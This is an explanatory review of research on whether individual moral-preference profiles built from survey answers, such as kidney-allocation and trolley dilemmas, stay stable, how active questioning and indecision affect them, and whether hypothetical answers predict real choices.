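Some evidence suggests that profiles settle with more data. As a check on their method, Boerstler and colleagues repeatedly refitted each participant's model to random portions of that person's data. The most and least accurate versions agreed on 90–98% of comparisons. Because the portions overlapped, this overstates how well two separate batches of that size would agree.

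If the weights stay fixed and the model is right, disagreement between two profiles should fall roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers. Disagreement was 17.3% for the logistic models at 60 answers per profile, so it would be about 12% at 120 answers, 9% at 240 and 6% at 480. These last three figures are projections. The kidney data, with up to 600 answers per participant, could be used to test whether real profiles follow this curve up to about 300 answers in each half.

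### Does the profile hold on a later day?

The larger kidney study followed people for about eight days. Keswani and colleagues fitted a logistic model to each session and measured how well the models' predictions agreed on 10,000 random comparisons. They corrected for chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Agreement was only slightly lower for sessions further apart. The rank correlation between the time gap and agreement was −0.12, where −1 would mean that a longer gap always went with lower agreement. The time gap therefore accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in the ranks. Most of the difference between a person's two profiles was already present when the sessions were two days apart, which would be expected if the main problem is that each profile is based on few answers.

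How consistently someone answered repeated questions predicted much better whether their profile stayed stable, with a correlation of 0.65. Random answers would also make a model fitted to 60 of them unstable, so the correlation doesn't show that inconsistent people keep revising their principles.

Keswani and colleagues also measured how well a profile predicts later answers. For each participant, they trained a small neural network, combined with the Bradley–Terry formula, on one session and tested it on all later sessions in batches of ten questions. Among people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, prediction error rose with the number of questions since training. The rise was statistically significant for networks trained on the first, third or fourth session, but not quite significant for those trained on the second.

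The rise in error was small compared with the initial error. For networks trained on the first session, the researchers' fitted curve puts the error for this unstable group at about 27% after ten questions and 31% after 240, assuming the regression uses natural logarithms. For people who were stable on both measures, the figures are about 15% and 17%, so a fresh profile of an unstable person was much less accurate than a week-old profile of a stable one.

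Part of the rise may come from boredom rather than profiles going out of date. Someone who answers carelessly by the fifth session becomes harder to predict even if her priorities are the same. To separate these explanations, the researchers could train a new network on a late session and see whether it predicts nearby answers better than the old one does. If it does, the person's way of answering has changed, but if both do equally badly, the late answers have become noisier.

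In either case, a decline that is barely visible over eight days could become large over several years, or it could level off.

### Choosing the next question

A quiz can need fewer questions if it uses earlier answers to choose the next one. Computer scientists call this *active learning*. One method picks the comparison that is closest to a tie under the current profile. A Bayesian method tracks many profiles that fit the answers so far and picks a question for which they predict different answers.

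The two methods can select different questions. The two imaginary profiles gave the same prediction when Ana had baked the cake and Ben was hungry, but different predictions when nobody was hungry. The Bayesian method would therefore select the case where nobody is hungry, even if another comparison were closer to a tie.

If people never made mistakes, well-chosen questions could identify a profile quickly. Suppose equality has a fixed weight of 1 and four other features can each have one of ten weights, which makes 10,000 possible profiles. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number that remain, so identifying the right one takes at least 14 questions. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) gives the general form of this minimum, which grows in proportion to d × log(1/ε), where d is the number of features and ε is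 the acceptable error. At this ideal rate, halving the error takes about one more question per feature, whereas with people who waver it takes four times as many answers.

Mistaken answers are especially harmful in methods that treat every answer as final. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) assumes that a person has one true set of preferences and never answers wrongly. Each answer permanently rules out some profiles, so one misclick could rule out the correct one. The same paper describes an earlier method by Bertsimas and O'Hair that allows for a limited number of inconsistent answers.

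Moral dilemmas are hard for active learning because people waver, may change their priorities and may not decide by adding up features. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues simulated all three problems in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024). Most of their simulated respondents had random weights on three to fifteen features and answered between 5 and 50 comparisons. The researchers tested the resulting profiles on 1,000 new comparisons and averaged the results over 50 respondents. They compared the tie-seeking and Bayesian methods with questions picked at random.

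When respondents' weights stayed the same and their answers contained no errors, both methods beat random questions. The researchers then changed the weights partway through. Some respondents began to rely on a single feature, others went from one feature to all of them, and others switched to entirely new weights. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered. Even after a complete switch, it overtook random questions within 20 more questions on average. But with ten features and a change after question 20 or 30, both methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the survey, and sometimes did worse. They had selected early questions to refine a profile that no longer applied, and they kept using the answers to those questions to select new ones.

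Active learning also lost much of its advantage when the model was wrong. For respondents who followed a short decision tree while the software fitted additive weights, the Bayesian method was slightly better than random questions after 30 comparisons when there were many features, and no better or even worse when there were few. Respondents who used features the software didn't know about were harder to predict under every method, and the more features were missing, the less the choice of questions mattered. A profile can therefore stop improving because its features can't represent the person's choices any more accurately.

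The effect of wavering depended on its cause. When respondents had fixed weights but made random errors in comparing the totals, they wavered mainly when the totals were close. The Bayesian method still outperformed random questions, after as few as 20 comparisons at one fairly high level of noise, but the tie-seeking method lost its advantage as the errors grew. When the weights themselves varied randomly from question to question, neither method helped much at almost any level of variation.

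Real people probably do some of both. In the kidney studies, people changed their answers more often on close calls, which fits fixed weights with random errors and is encouraging for the Bayesian method. But these results come from simulations, and Keswani and colleagues call for a study in which real participants answer both actively chosen and random questions. They suggest that if people's first few answers are likely to be unsettled, the software could ignore them or give recent answers more weight.

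Another approach is to avoid questions that are hard to answer. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) treats ambiguous comparisons as unreliable and searches for informative questions that a person can still answer confidently. Such questions can exist when the plausible profiles firmly predict opposite answers. They become rarer as the profiles converge, because nearly identical profiles predict different answers mainly on close calls. The method was tested on simulated preferences, text summaries and robot tuning, so it is unclear how well it works for moral dilemmas.

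### Accuracy as answers accumulate

The most direct way to see when a profile settles is to plot its accuracy against the number of answers behind it. Few studies of moral choices have done this for individuals. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had 450 people each make 20 choices between two actions in everyday moral dilemmas. A language model had first described the options along ten dimensions, such as privacy, tradition and social harmony. The researchers then fitted each person's weights on these dimensions using 1 to 19 answers, and tested each profile on answers they had left out.

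Accuracy rose steadily as participants gave more answers, so these profiles were still improving near the end of the survey. Letting participants correct the model's inferences in words helped most when there were few answers, and less as the number grew.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also fitted weights to ten random directions in the language model's representation of the text, instead of the ten meaningful dimensions. The accuracy of these profiles stayed flat as answers were added, and on the full set of answers it was 8.1 percentage points lower than that of the meaningful profiles. Accuracy can therefore level off after a few answers because the profile is built on the wrong features, so a flat curve is not enough evidence to stop asking questions unless accuracy is close to the limit set by the person's own consistency.

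Results from studies with different numbers of answers can't be combined into a single curve of accuracy against number of answers. A model fitted to 20 of a person's answers about kidneys was more accurate than one trained on about 200 answers to everyday dilemmas, but the tasks were too different for the comparison to mean much.

The number of answers needed also depends on the type of model. Keswani and colleagues could train small neural networks on a single session of 60 answers, but they did not try this with GPT-2, an early language model, because they considered 60 answers per person too few.

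None of these results provides a general stopping point. Some practical systems simply limit the number of questions. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) describes a method that asks clinicians to compare patient outcomes and stops after a fixed number of comparisons, chosen to fit the time they have. Reaching that limit doesn't mean that a clinician's profile has settled.

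### When to stop asking

A quiz maker can find a reasonable stopping point by testing the quiz on volunteers. The following procedure uses the ideas above, though no study has used it in this form.

Each volunteer answers the same number of questions, for example 60, on each of two days at least a week apart. The two sets should have the same mix of easy and hard questions, including about ten close calls that appear in both. The quiz maker fits a separate profile to each day's answers, then uses both profiles to predict the volunteer's choices in several thousand comparisons like those people will use the profile for. Profile stability is the share of comparisons on which the two predictions agree.

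That number needs two comparisons. The first is how often two different volunteers' profiles agree when each is also based on 60 answers. If one person's two profiles agree hardly more often than two strangers' profiles do, the quiz has not yet measured much that is specific to that person.

The other is a simulated respondent with the volunteer's own weights, fitted to all 120 of her answers. The quiz maker uses these weights in the Bradley–Terry formula to generate random answers to both days' questions, then fits a profile to each day's answers as before. If the simulated profiles disagree about as often as the real ones, a shortage of answers and ordinary wavering on close calls are enough to explain the disagreement, and more questions should help. If the real profiles disagree much more often, either something changed between the two days or the model doesn't suit the person, and more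 questions of the same kind are unlikely to make the profile settle.

When more questions should help, the quiz maker can repeat the test with 120 answers a day and then 240. If disagreement is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, each doubling removes a little under a third of the remaining disagreement, so each helps less than the one before. How many answers are worth the respondent's time depends on the use. A two-minute game could reasonably stop much earlier than software that advises a hospital.

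The two profiles can agree perfectly and still contain no information about the person. A hierarchical model that barely departs from the group average, for example, will produce nearly the same profile on both days, whatever she answers. The first day's profile should therefore also predict her second-day answers better than the most common answer among the other volunteers does. On the repeated close calls, it should do at least as well as predicting that she will give the same answer as last time. If it does worse, it is missing information in her earlier answers.

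The quiz maker should judge accuracy over the whole group. If a profile is right 85% of the time for one person, its accuracy measured on 30 answers has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so an improvement from 80% to 87% could easily be luck. For the same reason, the quiz shouldn't stop the first time one person's two profiles agree. It is safer to use the trial to set one number of questions for everyone.

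If the quiz also ranks a person's values, it should compare each gap between weights with its standard error. Suppose that after 240 answers her weight on equality is 1.0, her weight on need is 0.9, and the gap has a standard error of 0.2. The quiz should then report that the two values count about equally for her, rather than ask more questions until one ranks higher.

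## Is a changed answer noise or a change of mind?

Suppose a respondent is asked on Monday whether a kidney should go to a mother of two or a man who has waited seven years, and she chooses the mother. On Thursday she sees the same pair and chooses the man. She may have clicked the wrong button, or she may have changed her view about waiting lists. A profile should reflect a change of view but not a slip, and two answers aren't enough to tell which happened. The table lists the main explanations for a changed answer and the evidence that would support each.

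| Explanation | What happened | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | She misread the question or clicked the wrong patient. | She corrects the answer when she sees what she chose. |
| Indifference | Neither patient seemed to have the better claim. | She takes a "no preference" option if there is one, and a small extra advantage for either patient settles the matter. |
| Conflict | She saw strong reasons on both sides. | She would rather not choose, and a small extra advantage doesn't help. |
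| Wording or order | The phrasing or the previous question influenced her. | People who get a different wording or order, assigned at random, answer differently. |
| Preference formed while answering | She had no settled view when she began. | Her answers vary at first and then settle. |
| Considered change of view | A reason persuaded her. | She switches once, stays switched, answers related questions differently too, and can say why. |

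Slips probably explain little, since participants in one kidney study went back to correct fewer than 2% of their choices.

Response stability can't distinguish between the other explanations. A participant who chose the mother the first ten times and the man the last ten times would have a stability of 50%, although she changed her mind only once. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would average 59% over twenty answers. The order of the answers is more informative. If ten answers of each kind came in random order, the chance of a single clean switch would be about 1 in 92,000. With eight answers, split five to three, the chance would be 1 in 28, so researchers would need to combine several repeated pairs. They could look for such switches in the existing kidney data.

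### Undecided people who have to choose

Most of the surveys described so far forced people to pick an option. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) put 15 kidney comparisons to two groups. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the other could also choose to flip a coin. The second group chose the coin in 275 of its 930 answers, or about 30%.

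If undecided people were indifferent, each coin flip would be worth half a vote for each patient. Counted this way, the less popular patients got 22.7% of the votes in the group that could flip a coin, compared with 16.6% in the group that had to choose. Leaving out the coin flips gives 11.3%, which is too low to match. If the groups were otherwise alike, and the option to flip a coin only affected people who used it, those people would have chosen the more popular patient about 71% of the time when forced. Many of them must have leaned towards one patient but still not wanted to decide.

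Forced answers can also be consistent but misleading. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Participants who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. Someone like this might pick the lighter drinker every time, perhaps only to break a tie. A Bradley–Terry model could then give drinking a large weight, since a single drink always decides her choice, and wrongly predict that five extra drinks would outweigh having a child to support.

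In a second survey, McElfresh and colleagues turned several explanations of indecision into formulas and fitted each to individual people's answers. Of the 106 people who chose the coin at least once, 29 were best described by a formula in which people are undecided when the patients seem nearly equal, and 22 by one in which people are undecided when both patients seem deserving. The formula for conflict, in which people are reluctant to choose unless one patient does well enough on every feature, was best for nobody. This counts against that strict version of conflict, but other versions might do better. With only 20 answers per person, it was hard to tell the formulas apart.

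Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, offer another way to separate indifference from conflict. Their model adds up the reasons for each option separately. If a trolley must hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich, both totals are close to zero. If it must hit either the respondent's mother or a thousand strangers, both totals are high. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the totals, which could be zero in both cases. It could then predict a 50% chance of each answer in both, even though the respondent cares far more about the second choice.

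In Flanigan and Si's simulations, the software needed considerably fewer questions when respondents could say they were undecided, even if they didn't say whether they were indifferent or torn. Real people might also use that option to skip questions that take effort. *Who Gets the Kidney?* points out that indecision can also mean that someone needs more time to deliberate. That person's later answer might then differ for a good reason.

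### The influence of the previous question

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) surveyed 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one scenario, Switch, a person can save five people by diverting a runaway boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In another, Push, the person can save five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path. In Drop, a variant of Push, the person uses a lever to drop the victim onto the track.

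Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came after Push or Drop. The average for Push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. Of the participants who saw Switch first, 24% rated Push and Switch the same, compared with 45% of those who saw Push first.

*Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) describes a similar pattern in earlier research. Judgments of actions that people normally accept shifted, but only right after an action that they reject; judgments of other actions didn't shift. Such an effect is systematic, but it would look random in a survey that shuffles its questions. A respondent might judge Switch more harshly on Monday than on Thursday because it followed Push only on Monday. To detect this, the researcher would have to check whether answers depend on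 the preceding question.

These effects were about as large among the philosophers as among the other academics, and no smaller among those who said they already had a stable opinion about such cases. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the two actions the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. That subgroup had only 99 people, so its larger gap could be due to chance. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed that order affects philosophers too.

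Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a programme that would certainly save some people and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of how many people would die, but only 32% did when the same options were worded in terms of how many would be saved.

General principles may be steadier than judgments about cases, but the evidence is mixed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which philosophers saw the cases also influenced which principles they endorsed afterwards. For example, 62% endorsed the doctrine of double effect after one order and 46% after the other. This doctrine holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, so the effect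 had disappeared. However, philosophers' views on a principle about harming people face to face still depended on whether they had seen Push or Drop.

These experiments compared groups of people who saw the cases in different orders. They show that order can change an answer, but not how much of one person's week-to-week inconsistency is due to order.

### Four groups of kidney respondents

Keswani and colleagues looked for different kinds of change among their 404 participants. They split the group at the median twice, once by how consistently each person answered the repeated pairs and once by how well the models fitted to that person's separate sessions agreed.

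| People | Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | What happened over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | More stable | More stable | They relied increasingly on their most important feature. |
| 49 | More stable | Less stable | They also came to rely on fewer features, but started with more. |
| 55 | Less stable | More stable | They kept using many features in much the same way. |
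| 153 | Less stable | Less stable | They kept using many features, and the importance of each kept shifting. |

Splitting at the median puts about half the participants in the less stable group on each measure, however consistent they are. The group sizes therefore don't show how many people have unsteady moral views.

The simplification in the first two groups was modest. Keswani and colleagues measured how evenly each model spread importance over the eight features. The correlation between this evenness and the session number was −0.23 in the group of 147 and −0.19 in the group of 49, so session number accounts for about 4–5% of the variation. In the group of 55 the correlation was −0.08, which could be due to chance.

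The evidence that the group of 153 kept changing priorities is weaker than it looks. Keswani and colleagues added up the squared changes in each feature's importance from one session to the next. This running total can't fall, and a model fitted to 60 answers gives slightly different weights each time, so the total would rise even for someone whose priorities never changed. It was high in this group, but they accept that these participants may have answered more randomly.

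The number of sessions people attended could also have affected which group they were placed in. The model stability score adds up the agreement between consecutive sessions, so unless the researchers corrected for attendance, someone who attended three sessions would tend to score lower than an equally steady person who attended five.

### Tired, or clearer about what matters?

Suppose a participant uses all eight features in the first session, but in the fourth session decides almost entirely by years of life gained. She may be tired. Reading sixteen facts about two patients, sixty times in a row, is a lot of work, and comparing the patients only on the most important feature takes less effort.

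She may also have worked out what she thinks. Keswani and colleagues cite the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form preferences as they choose. Someone who has never thought about kidney allocation might begin by giving every factor a little weight, then realize that most of them don't matter to her. She would have had no view when she gave her early answers, so they would be neither mistakes nor evidence of a view she later gave up.

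Someone who has grown tired and someone whose priorities have become clearer would both be expected to consider fewer features of each dilemma, answer faster and contradict themselves less. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't reveal why someone's preferences changed. More sessions of the same kind wouldn't help, since both people could keep using the simpler rule.

Changing the conditions might help distinguish tired participants from those who have clarified their values. If participants answered five questions a day instead of sixty, the tired ones should return to using more features, while the others should not. Researchers could also show two patients who differ only in a feature that the participant has stopped using, such as drinking. A tired person could easily consider drinking when nothing else differs. Someone who has decided that drinking is irrelevant should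 ask for a coin toss. If the survey doesn't offer one, she might pick the lighter drinker anyway, as would someone who still cares slightly about drinking, so this test wouldn't always settle the question. Researchers can also ask participants why their answers changed, although people may not know.

### When a constant principle gives different answers

A person can also give different answers because the situation has changed. In *Local Justice and Machine Learning* (2023), Chen, Williams and colleagues asked 33 people to imagine an epidemic with too few doses of a cure. Each person answered 20 questions, choosing between plans that prioritized groups such as caregivers, the elderly or essential workers for the next doses. The questions included the number of people in each group who had already been cured.

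Chen and colleagues' model gives each group a weight and a threshold. Once the share of a group that has been cured reaches its threshold, curing more of its members adds nothing to the score:

Score = sum over all groups of weight × (share cured or threshold, whichever is smaller)

Suppose someone gives caregivers a weight of 3 and a threshold of 40%, and the elderly a weight of 2 and a threshold of 80%. When 20% of each group has been cured, curing another 10% of caregivers adds 0.3 to the score and curing another 10% of the elderly adds 0.2, so she puts caregivers first. When 50% of each group has been cured, caregivers are past their threshold and curing more of them adds nothing, so she puts the elderly first. Her weights and thresholds haven't changed, but in a model without thresholds, her second answer would contradict her first.

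On average, participants favoured caregivers when few people had been cured, and gave more priority to the elderly and to people who had followed health advice as the number cured rose. The researchers found that these inferred priorities matched participants' written explanations. But they had only 33 participants, did not claim statistical significance, and estimated six weights and six thresholds from each person's 20 answers. The study is therefore better evidence of how such a principle could work than of how many people hold one.

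Whether someone has changed her principles can depend on how fully the researcher describes those principles. Chen and colleagues give the example of a storm-damaged hospital in New Orleans where the staff could not evacuate every patient. They say the staff changed their principle over several days, from favouring the most vulnerable patients to doing the most good overall. One could also say the staff followed one principle throughout, which was to put the most vulnerable first for as long as everyone could be saved.

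A participant might believe that younger patients should usually get priority for a kidney, but that older patients should sometimes get one too. If the same pair came up ten times, she might deliberately choose the younger patient seven times and the older one three times. A Bradley–Terry model would treat her three choices of the older patient as random error. The order of her answers might reveal her policy. The kidney questions don't mention earlier allocations, but she may remember her own answers, and she would then be more likely to choose the older patient after choosing the younger one several times in a row.

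If she instead considered each pair in isolation, her answers might not reflect this belief. Flanigan and Si prove that pairwise comparisons can't reveal some principles about how a whole set of decisions should turn out. To learn about those principles, a researcher would have to ask about complete policies, such as what share of kidneys should go to people over 65.

### Which answer should count?

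Anyone building a profile has to decide how to handle contradictory answers, even when nobody knows what caused them. They could use the first answer, the latest, the average, or the one the person gives after reflection.

People give their first answer before they get bored and before other questions can influence them. Those who saw Switch first, for example, judged it without having just read about pushing a hiker to his death. But a first answer may be the least informed. Reading Push might make someone notice a real objection to Switch, for instance that it too kills a person who was in no danger. Her harsher second judgment of Switch would then be an improvement.

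Using the latest answer respects a person's right to change her mind. A new will replaces an old one for the same reason, but the law usually requires a signature and witnesses, which help show that the will was deliberate. The last answer in a long survey has no such safeguard, and it may be the one the respondent thought about least. Some learning methods give more weight to recent choices, which makes sense if her views are developing but makes the profile less accurate if her attention is fading.

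Averaging works well for slips and random wavering, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out, but it works badly when someone has changed her mind. Suppose she used to care only about equality and now cares only about need. Her average profile gives each a weight of 0.5. If one division scores 1 on equality and 0 on need, another scores 0 and 1, and a compromise scores 0.6 on both, the compromise scores highest under the average profile. She would not have chosen it before or after her change of mind, though it might suit someone torn between the two values.

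A person seems most likely to stand by an answer she gave after reflection, but equally careful thought might lead her to different answers depending on which case she considered first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of their participants to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first boxcar scenario, compared with 49 for the others. They were also less likely to give the two boxcar scenarios the same rating (39%, compared with 54%). But the order of the scenarios affected their answers just as much as it affected the other participants' answers.

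Several days of reading and discussion might do more than a minute and a half of reflection, but the philosophers were still affected despite years of training. Somebody would also have to decide when a person had reflected enough, and a designer who disliked the person's answer could always ask her to think again.

None of these rules suits every cause of change, so a profile shouldn't apply one of them to everybody. When a respondent contradicts herself on an important question, the software can show her both answers and ask which she stands by. If the woman who chose the mother on Monday and the man on Thursday says the first answer was a mistake, the profile should drop only that answer. If she says she now cares more about waiting time, her older answers to other questions about waiting should count for less too. If she says she can't decide, the profile should record that, and software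 acting for her should leave such choices to her.

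## Do people act as their answers say they would?

People's hypothetical answers seem to match their real choices closely when the task is to divide something between strangers, but can differ a lot from those choices when people could profit from someone's pain or have to hurt one victim to spare others. Economists call a systematic difference of this kind *hypothetical bias*.

### Setting a stranger's pay

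The strongest evidence that hypothetical answers can be trusted comes from Hufe and Weishaar's *Just Cheap Talk?* (2025). They asked 1,602 American adults to divide monthly earnings between two people. Respondents saw each person's gender, age, education, parents' education, working hours and current earnings, then moved a slider to set what each should get.

Half of the respondents saw only imaginary people. The researchers told the other half that one of the people they would see was real, and that one respondent's choice would set this person's pay for a month. They had in fact hired a 26-year-old woman on a one-month contract. She would get $500 regardless, plus up to $5,200 depending on the choice.

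All respondents answered the same five questions. The table shows the average share they gave to the first person in each pair. Hufe and Weishaar don't report confidence intervals, so the intervals here are calculated from their estimates and p-values.

| Question | Share when everyone was imaginary | Change when one person was real (percentage points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
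| 1 | 59.6% | +1.1 | −1.0 to +3.2 |
| 2 | 27.9% | +0.1 | −1.7 to +1.9 |
| 3 | 56.6% | +0.7 | −1.8 to +3.2 |
| 4 | 36.9% | −0.8 | −2.5 to +0.8 |
| 5 | 70.0% | −0.9 | −2.6 to +0.9 |

An average shift of more than about three points is unlikely on any of these questions. The spread of answers was also similar in the two groups.

The incentive may have been weak despite the large sums. About 800 people in the real-person group answered an average of seven questions each, and only one of those roughly 5,600 answers would count. The average pair had $11,420 to divide, so the expected stake was about $2 per answer. Respondents also took no longer to decide when a real person might be affected, perhaps because they were already careful when everyone was imaginary or because they ignored such a small chance.

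Respondents were also impartial spectators, with nothing of their own to lose. The result is encouraging for questions about other people's shares, but we can't infer from it whether someone who offers a friend half of an imaginary lottery win would hand over real money.

A week later, 709 of the respondents answered three of the questions again. Hufe and Weishaar calculated the correlation between each person's two sets of answers, which averaged 0.56. This average can be high even if the tool doesn't tell people apart, because two strangers' answers will also correlate if everyone agrees that a full-time worker should earn more than someone who works two hours a week. To test whether it does, we have to check, one question at a time, whether those who gave the first person more in the first week also did so in the second. The correlations for single questions were only 0.33 to 0.41.

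One encouraging result about individuals is that hypothetical answers in the follow-up matched people's earlier real-stakes answers at least as well as they matched earlier hypothetical ones. All the follow-up questions were hypothetical, so people from the real-person group had now answered the same questions both with and without a real person involved. When Hufe and Weishaar pooled the questions, the correlation between the two weeks was 0.66 in this group and 0.55 among people whose questions had been hypothetical both times, though pooling inflates both numbers.

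### Keeping money while someone else gets hurt

The results were very different when participants could keep the money themselves. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each and told them that another volunteer was due to get 20 electric shocks. Before each shock, the participant could pay up to £1 to weaken it, and paying the full £1 cancelled it. At the end, a random multiplier could turn the remaining money into as much as £200.

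Participants had met the other volunteer and felt a mild sample shock, and they watched the volunteer's hand react on a video feed. The volunteer was really an accomplice, and the videos were prerecorded. The researchers excluded another four people who had serious doubts about the set-up.

Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do. On average, they kept £1.53 of the imaginary £20, while the people with real money kept £12.52, a difference of about £11 (95% interval roughly £8 to £14). When FeldmanHall and colleagues described the experiment to 88 others, 74% expected the opposite, that participants would keep less money when the shocks were real.

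Some of the gap may come from the wording of the hypothetical question. It offered a choice between spending the £20 to prevent all the shocks and keeping the money, while the real version let people make 20 separate decisions. Someone who would have spent 40p a round had no obvious way to say so in the hypothetical version. The published average and spread match what we would see if two of the 26 readers chose to keep all £20 and the other 24 chose to keep nothing.

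FeldmanHall and colleagues then made the hypothetical version more realistic in steps. One group read a fuller description, another worked through 20 imaginary rounds on a computer, and a third also met the other volunteer and felt the sample shock. The amount people kept rose at each step. The third group knew the money and the remaining shocks were imaginary, but kept about as much as the people with real money. It had only 15 members, so a true difference of £3 in either direction is possible.

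The size of the original gap therefore seems to depend heavily on how much people know about the situation they imagine. Participants in the real version rated the sample shock 3.25 out of 10 for pain, but someone who has only read that the shocks are "painful" may picture something much worse and offer more to prevent it.

A simpler and more common test is the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money between herself and a stranger who has no say. In *Economic Games on the Internet* (2012), Amir, Rand and Gal found that online participants gave away less when a dollar was at stake than when no money was. This fits the idea that people overstate their generosity when giving costs them nothing. But the result compares averages, so it doesn't show whether the people who are most generous with imaginary money are also the most generous with real money.

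### One mouse or five

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, turned a sacrificial dilemma into a real decision. Each student entered a room with two cages wired to a shock machine, one with five mice and the other with one. The experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse got a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

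Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button. Among 83 others who only read about the situation, 66% said they would.

The students had also rated ten hypothetical dilemmas about harming one person to save several. Those who found the sacrifice more acceptable were more likely to say they would press the button in the written mouse dilemma (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 means no association). Among the students who faced real mice, the odds ratio was 1.35 and the association was not statistically significant. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for actual behaviour.

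This conclusion was too strong for the data. The 95% intervals, calculated from the published test results, run from about 1.1 to 4.3 for the written dilemma and from 0.7 to 2.7 for the real one. They overlap so much that the association could be equally strong in both cases. Two critics, Evans and Brandt, tested the difference directly and found it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept this in their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, but point out that the study had too few participants for that test to settle the matter.

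The timing may also have exaggerated the difference between the two associations. The students who faced the cages had rated the ten dilemmas one to two weeks earlier, whereas the others apparently answered everything in one sitting. About one in seven people reverses their judgment of such a dilemma within a week, so the delay alone could have weakened the association in the first group.

The students had rated separately how appropriate it was to sacrifice the one and how appropriate it was not to. Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalysed the data by subtracting one rating from the other, since the real decision was a choice between the two. This gave an odds ratio of 1.56 (p = 0.077), which they regard as weak evidence of a link and no evidence against one. Bostyn and Roets object that the subtraction assumes both ratings matter equally, and say that a small effect would hardly change their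 conclusion.

Plunkett and Greene also argue that the study rests on a misunderstanding of what these dilemmas are for. Psychologists use them to find out why the same person approves of diverting a trolley but not of pushing a man in front of it. On this view, faulting the dilemmas for not predicting differences between people is like faulting an optical illusion for not measuring eyesight. This is a fair defence of the dilemmas as a research tool, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to build a moral profile from them, because a profile is supposed to describe how one person differs from another.

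The students may also have doubted the set-up. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford suspect that many did, because Stanley Milgram's experiments with fake shocks are so well known. When the researchers asked afterwards, students said they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shock would come. But most had felt very uncomfortable, and leaving out the most sceptical students did not change the results.

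In a later study, *Beyond Hypotheticals*, 438 participants had to decide whether to let two people get a real, painful shock or to shock a third person instead. This time, answers to traditional hypothetical dilemmas did predict what participants did. If this is the experiment that one of its researchers describes in Psyche's *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, participants had answered the dilemmas two weeks before they came to the laboratory, so the link held despite the delay.

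This study is better evidence than the mouse experiment because it was larger and its victims were human. A reliable association can still be weak, though, and someone who accepts a brief shock to one person might not accept that person's death.

### When people behave better than predicted

People sometimes behave more morally than they say they would. In *Are we more moral than we think?* (2011), Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould gave some people a chance to cheat on a maths test and asked others to predict what they would do if given the same chance. Those who could cheat did so less than the forecasters predicted. They also showed stronger physical signs of emotion, which the researchers think helped to keep them honest.

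Colman and colleagues ran an experiment with meals that they had set aside for children in a Ugandan orphanage. Participants could click a switch so that one child lost a meal instead of five, and fewer clicked than predicted they would. In a hypothetical version, 91% of British and 73% of Chinese participants predicted that they would click. When the meals were real, 80% and 49% did.

So people were more willing than predicted to sacrifice a mouse and less willing than predicted to sacrifice a child's meal. Bostyn and Roets suggest that the kind of harm explains the difference. An electric shock inflicts pain, whereas the orphans only lost part of a benefit that the experiment had provided, and that loss happened weeks later on another continent. Colman and colleagues point out that one study harmed animals and the other harmed people. Since the studies differ in all these ways, we can't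 tell which difference matters.

### Cost, emotion and being watched

One explanation for these gaps is that hypothetical answers fail to predict behavior when acting on them would leave the person worse off, when the real situation is emotional, or when someone is watching. The table lists the main results.

| Study | Decision | Hypothetical | Real | Could participants gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
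| Hufe and Weishaar | Share for the first person (question 1) | 59.6% | 60.7% | No |
| FeldmanHall and colleagues | Money kept out of £20 | £1.53 | £12.52 | Yes |
| Bostyn and colleagues | Shock one mouse instead of five | 66% | 84% | No |
| Colman and colleagues, British participants | Take one child's meal instead of five | 91% | 80% | No |
| Colman and colleagues, Chinese participants | Take one child's meal instead of five | 73% | 49% | No |
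| Teper and colleagues | Cheat on a test | More | Less | Yes |

What people stood to lose explains only some of these results. It fits the first two rows well, where people answered consistently when they had nothing to lose but not when they could keep the money. But participants had no money at stake in the mouse and orphanage experiments, and the gaps there still ranged from 11 to 24 percentage points. In the cheating experiment, people passed up more of a personal advantage than the forecasters expected. Personal loss also can't explain the realistic hypothetical version of the shock experiment, where people kept about as much imaginary money as others kept real money.

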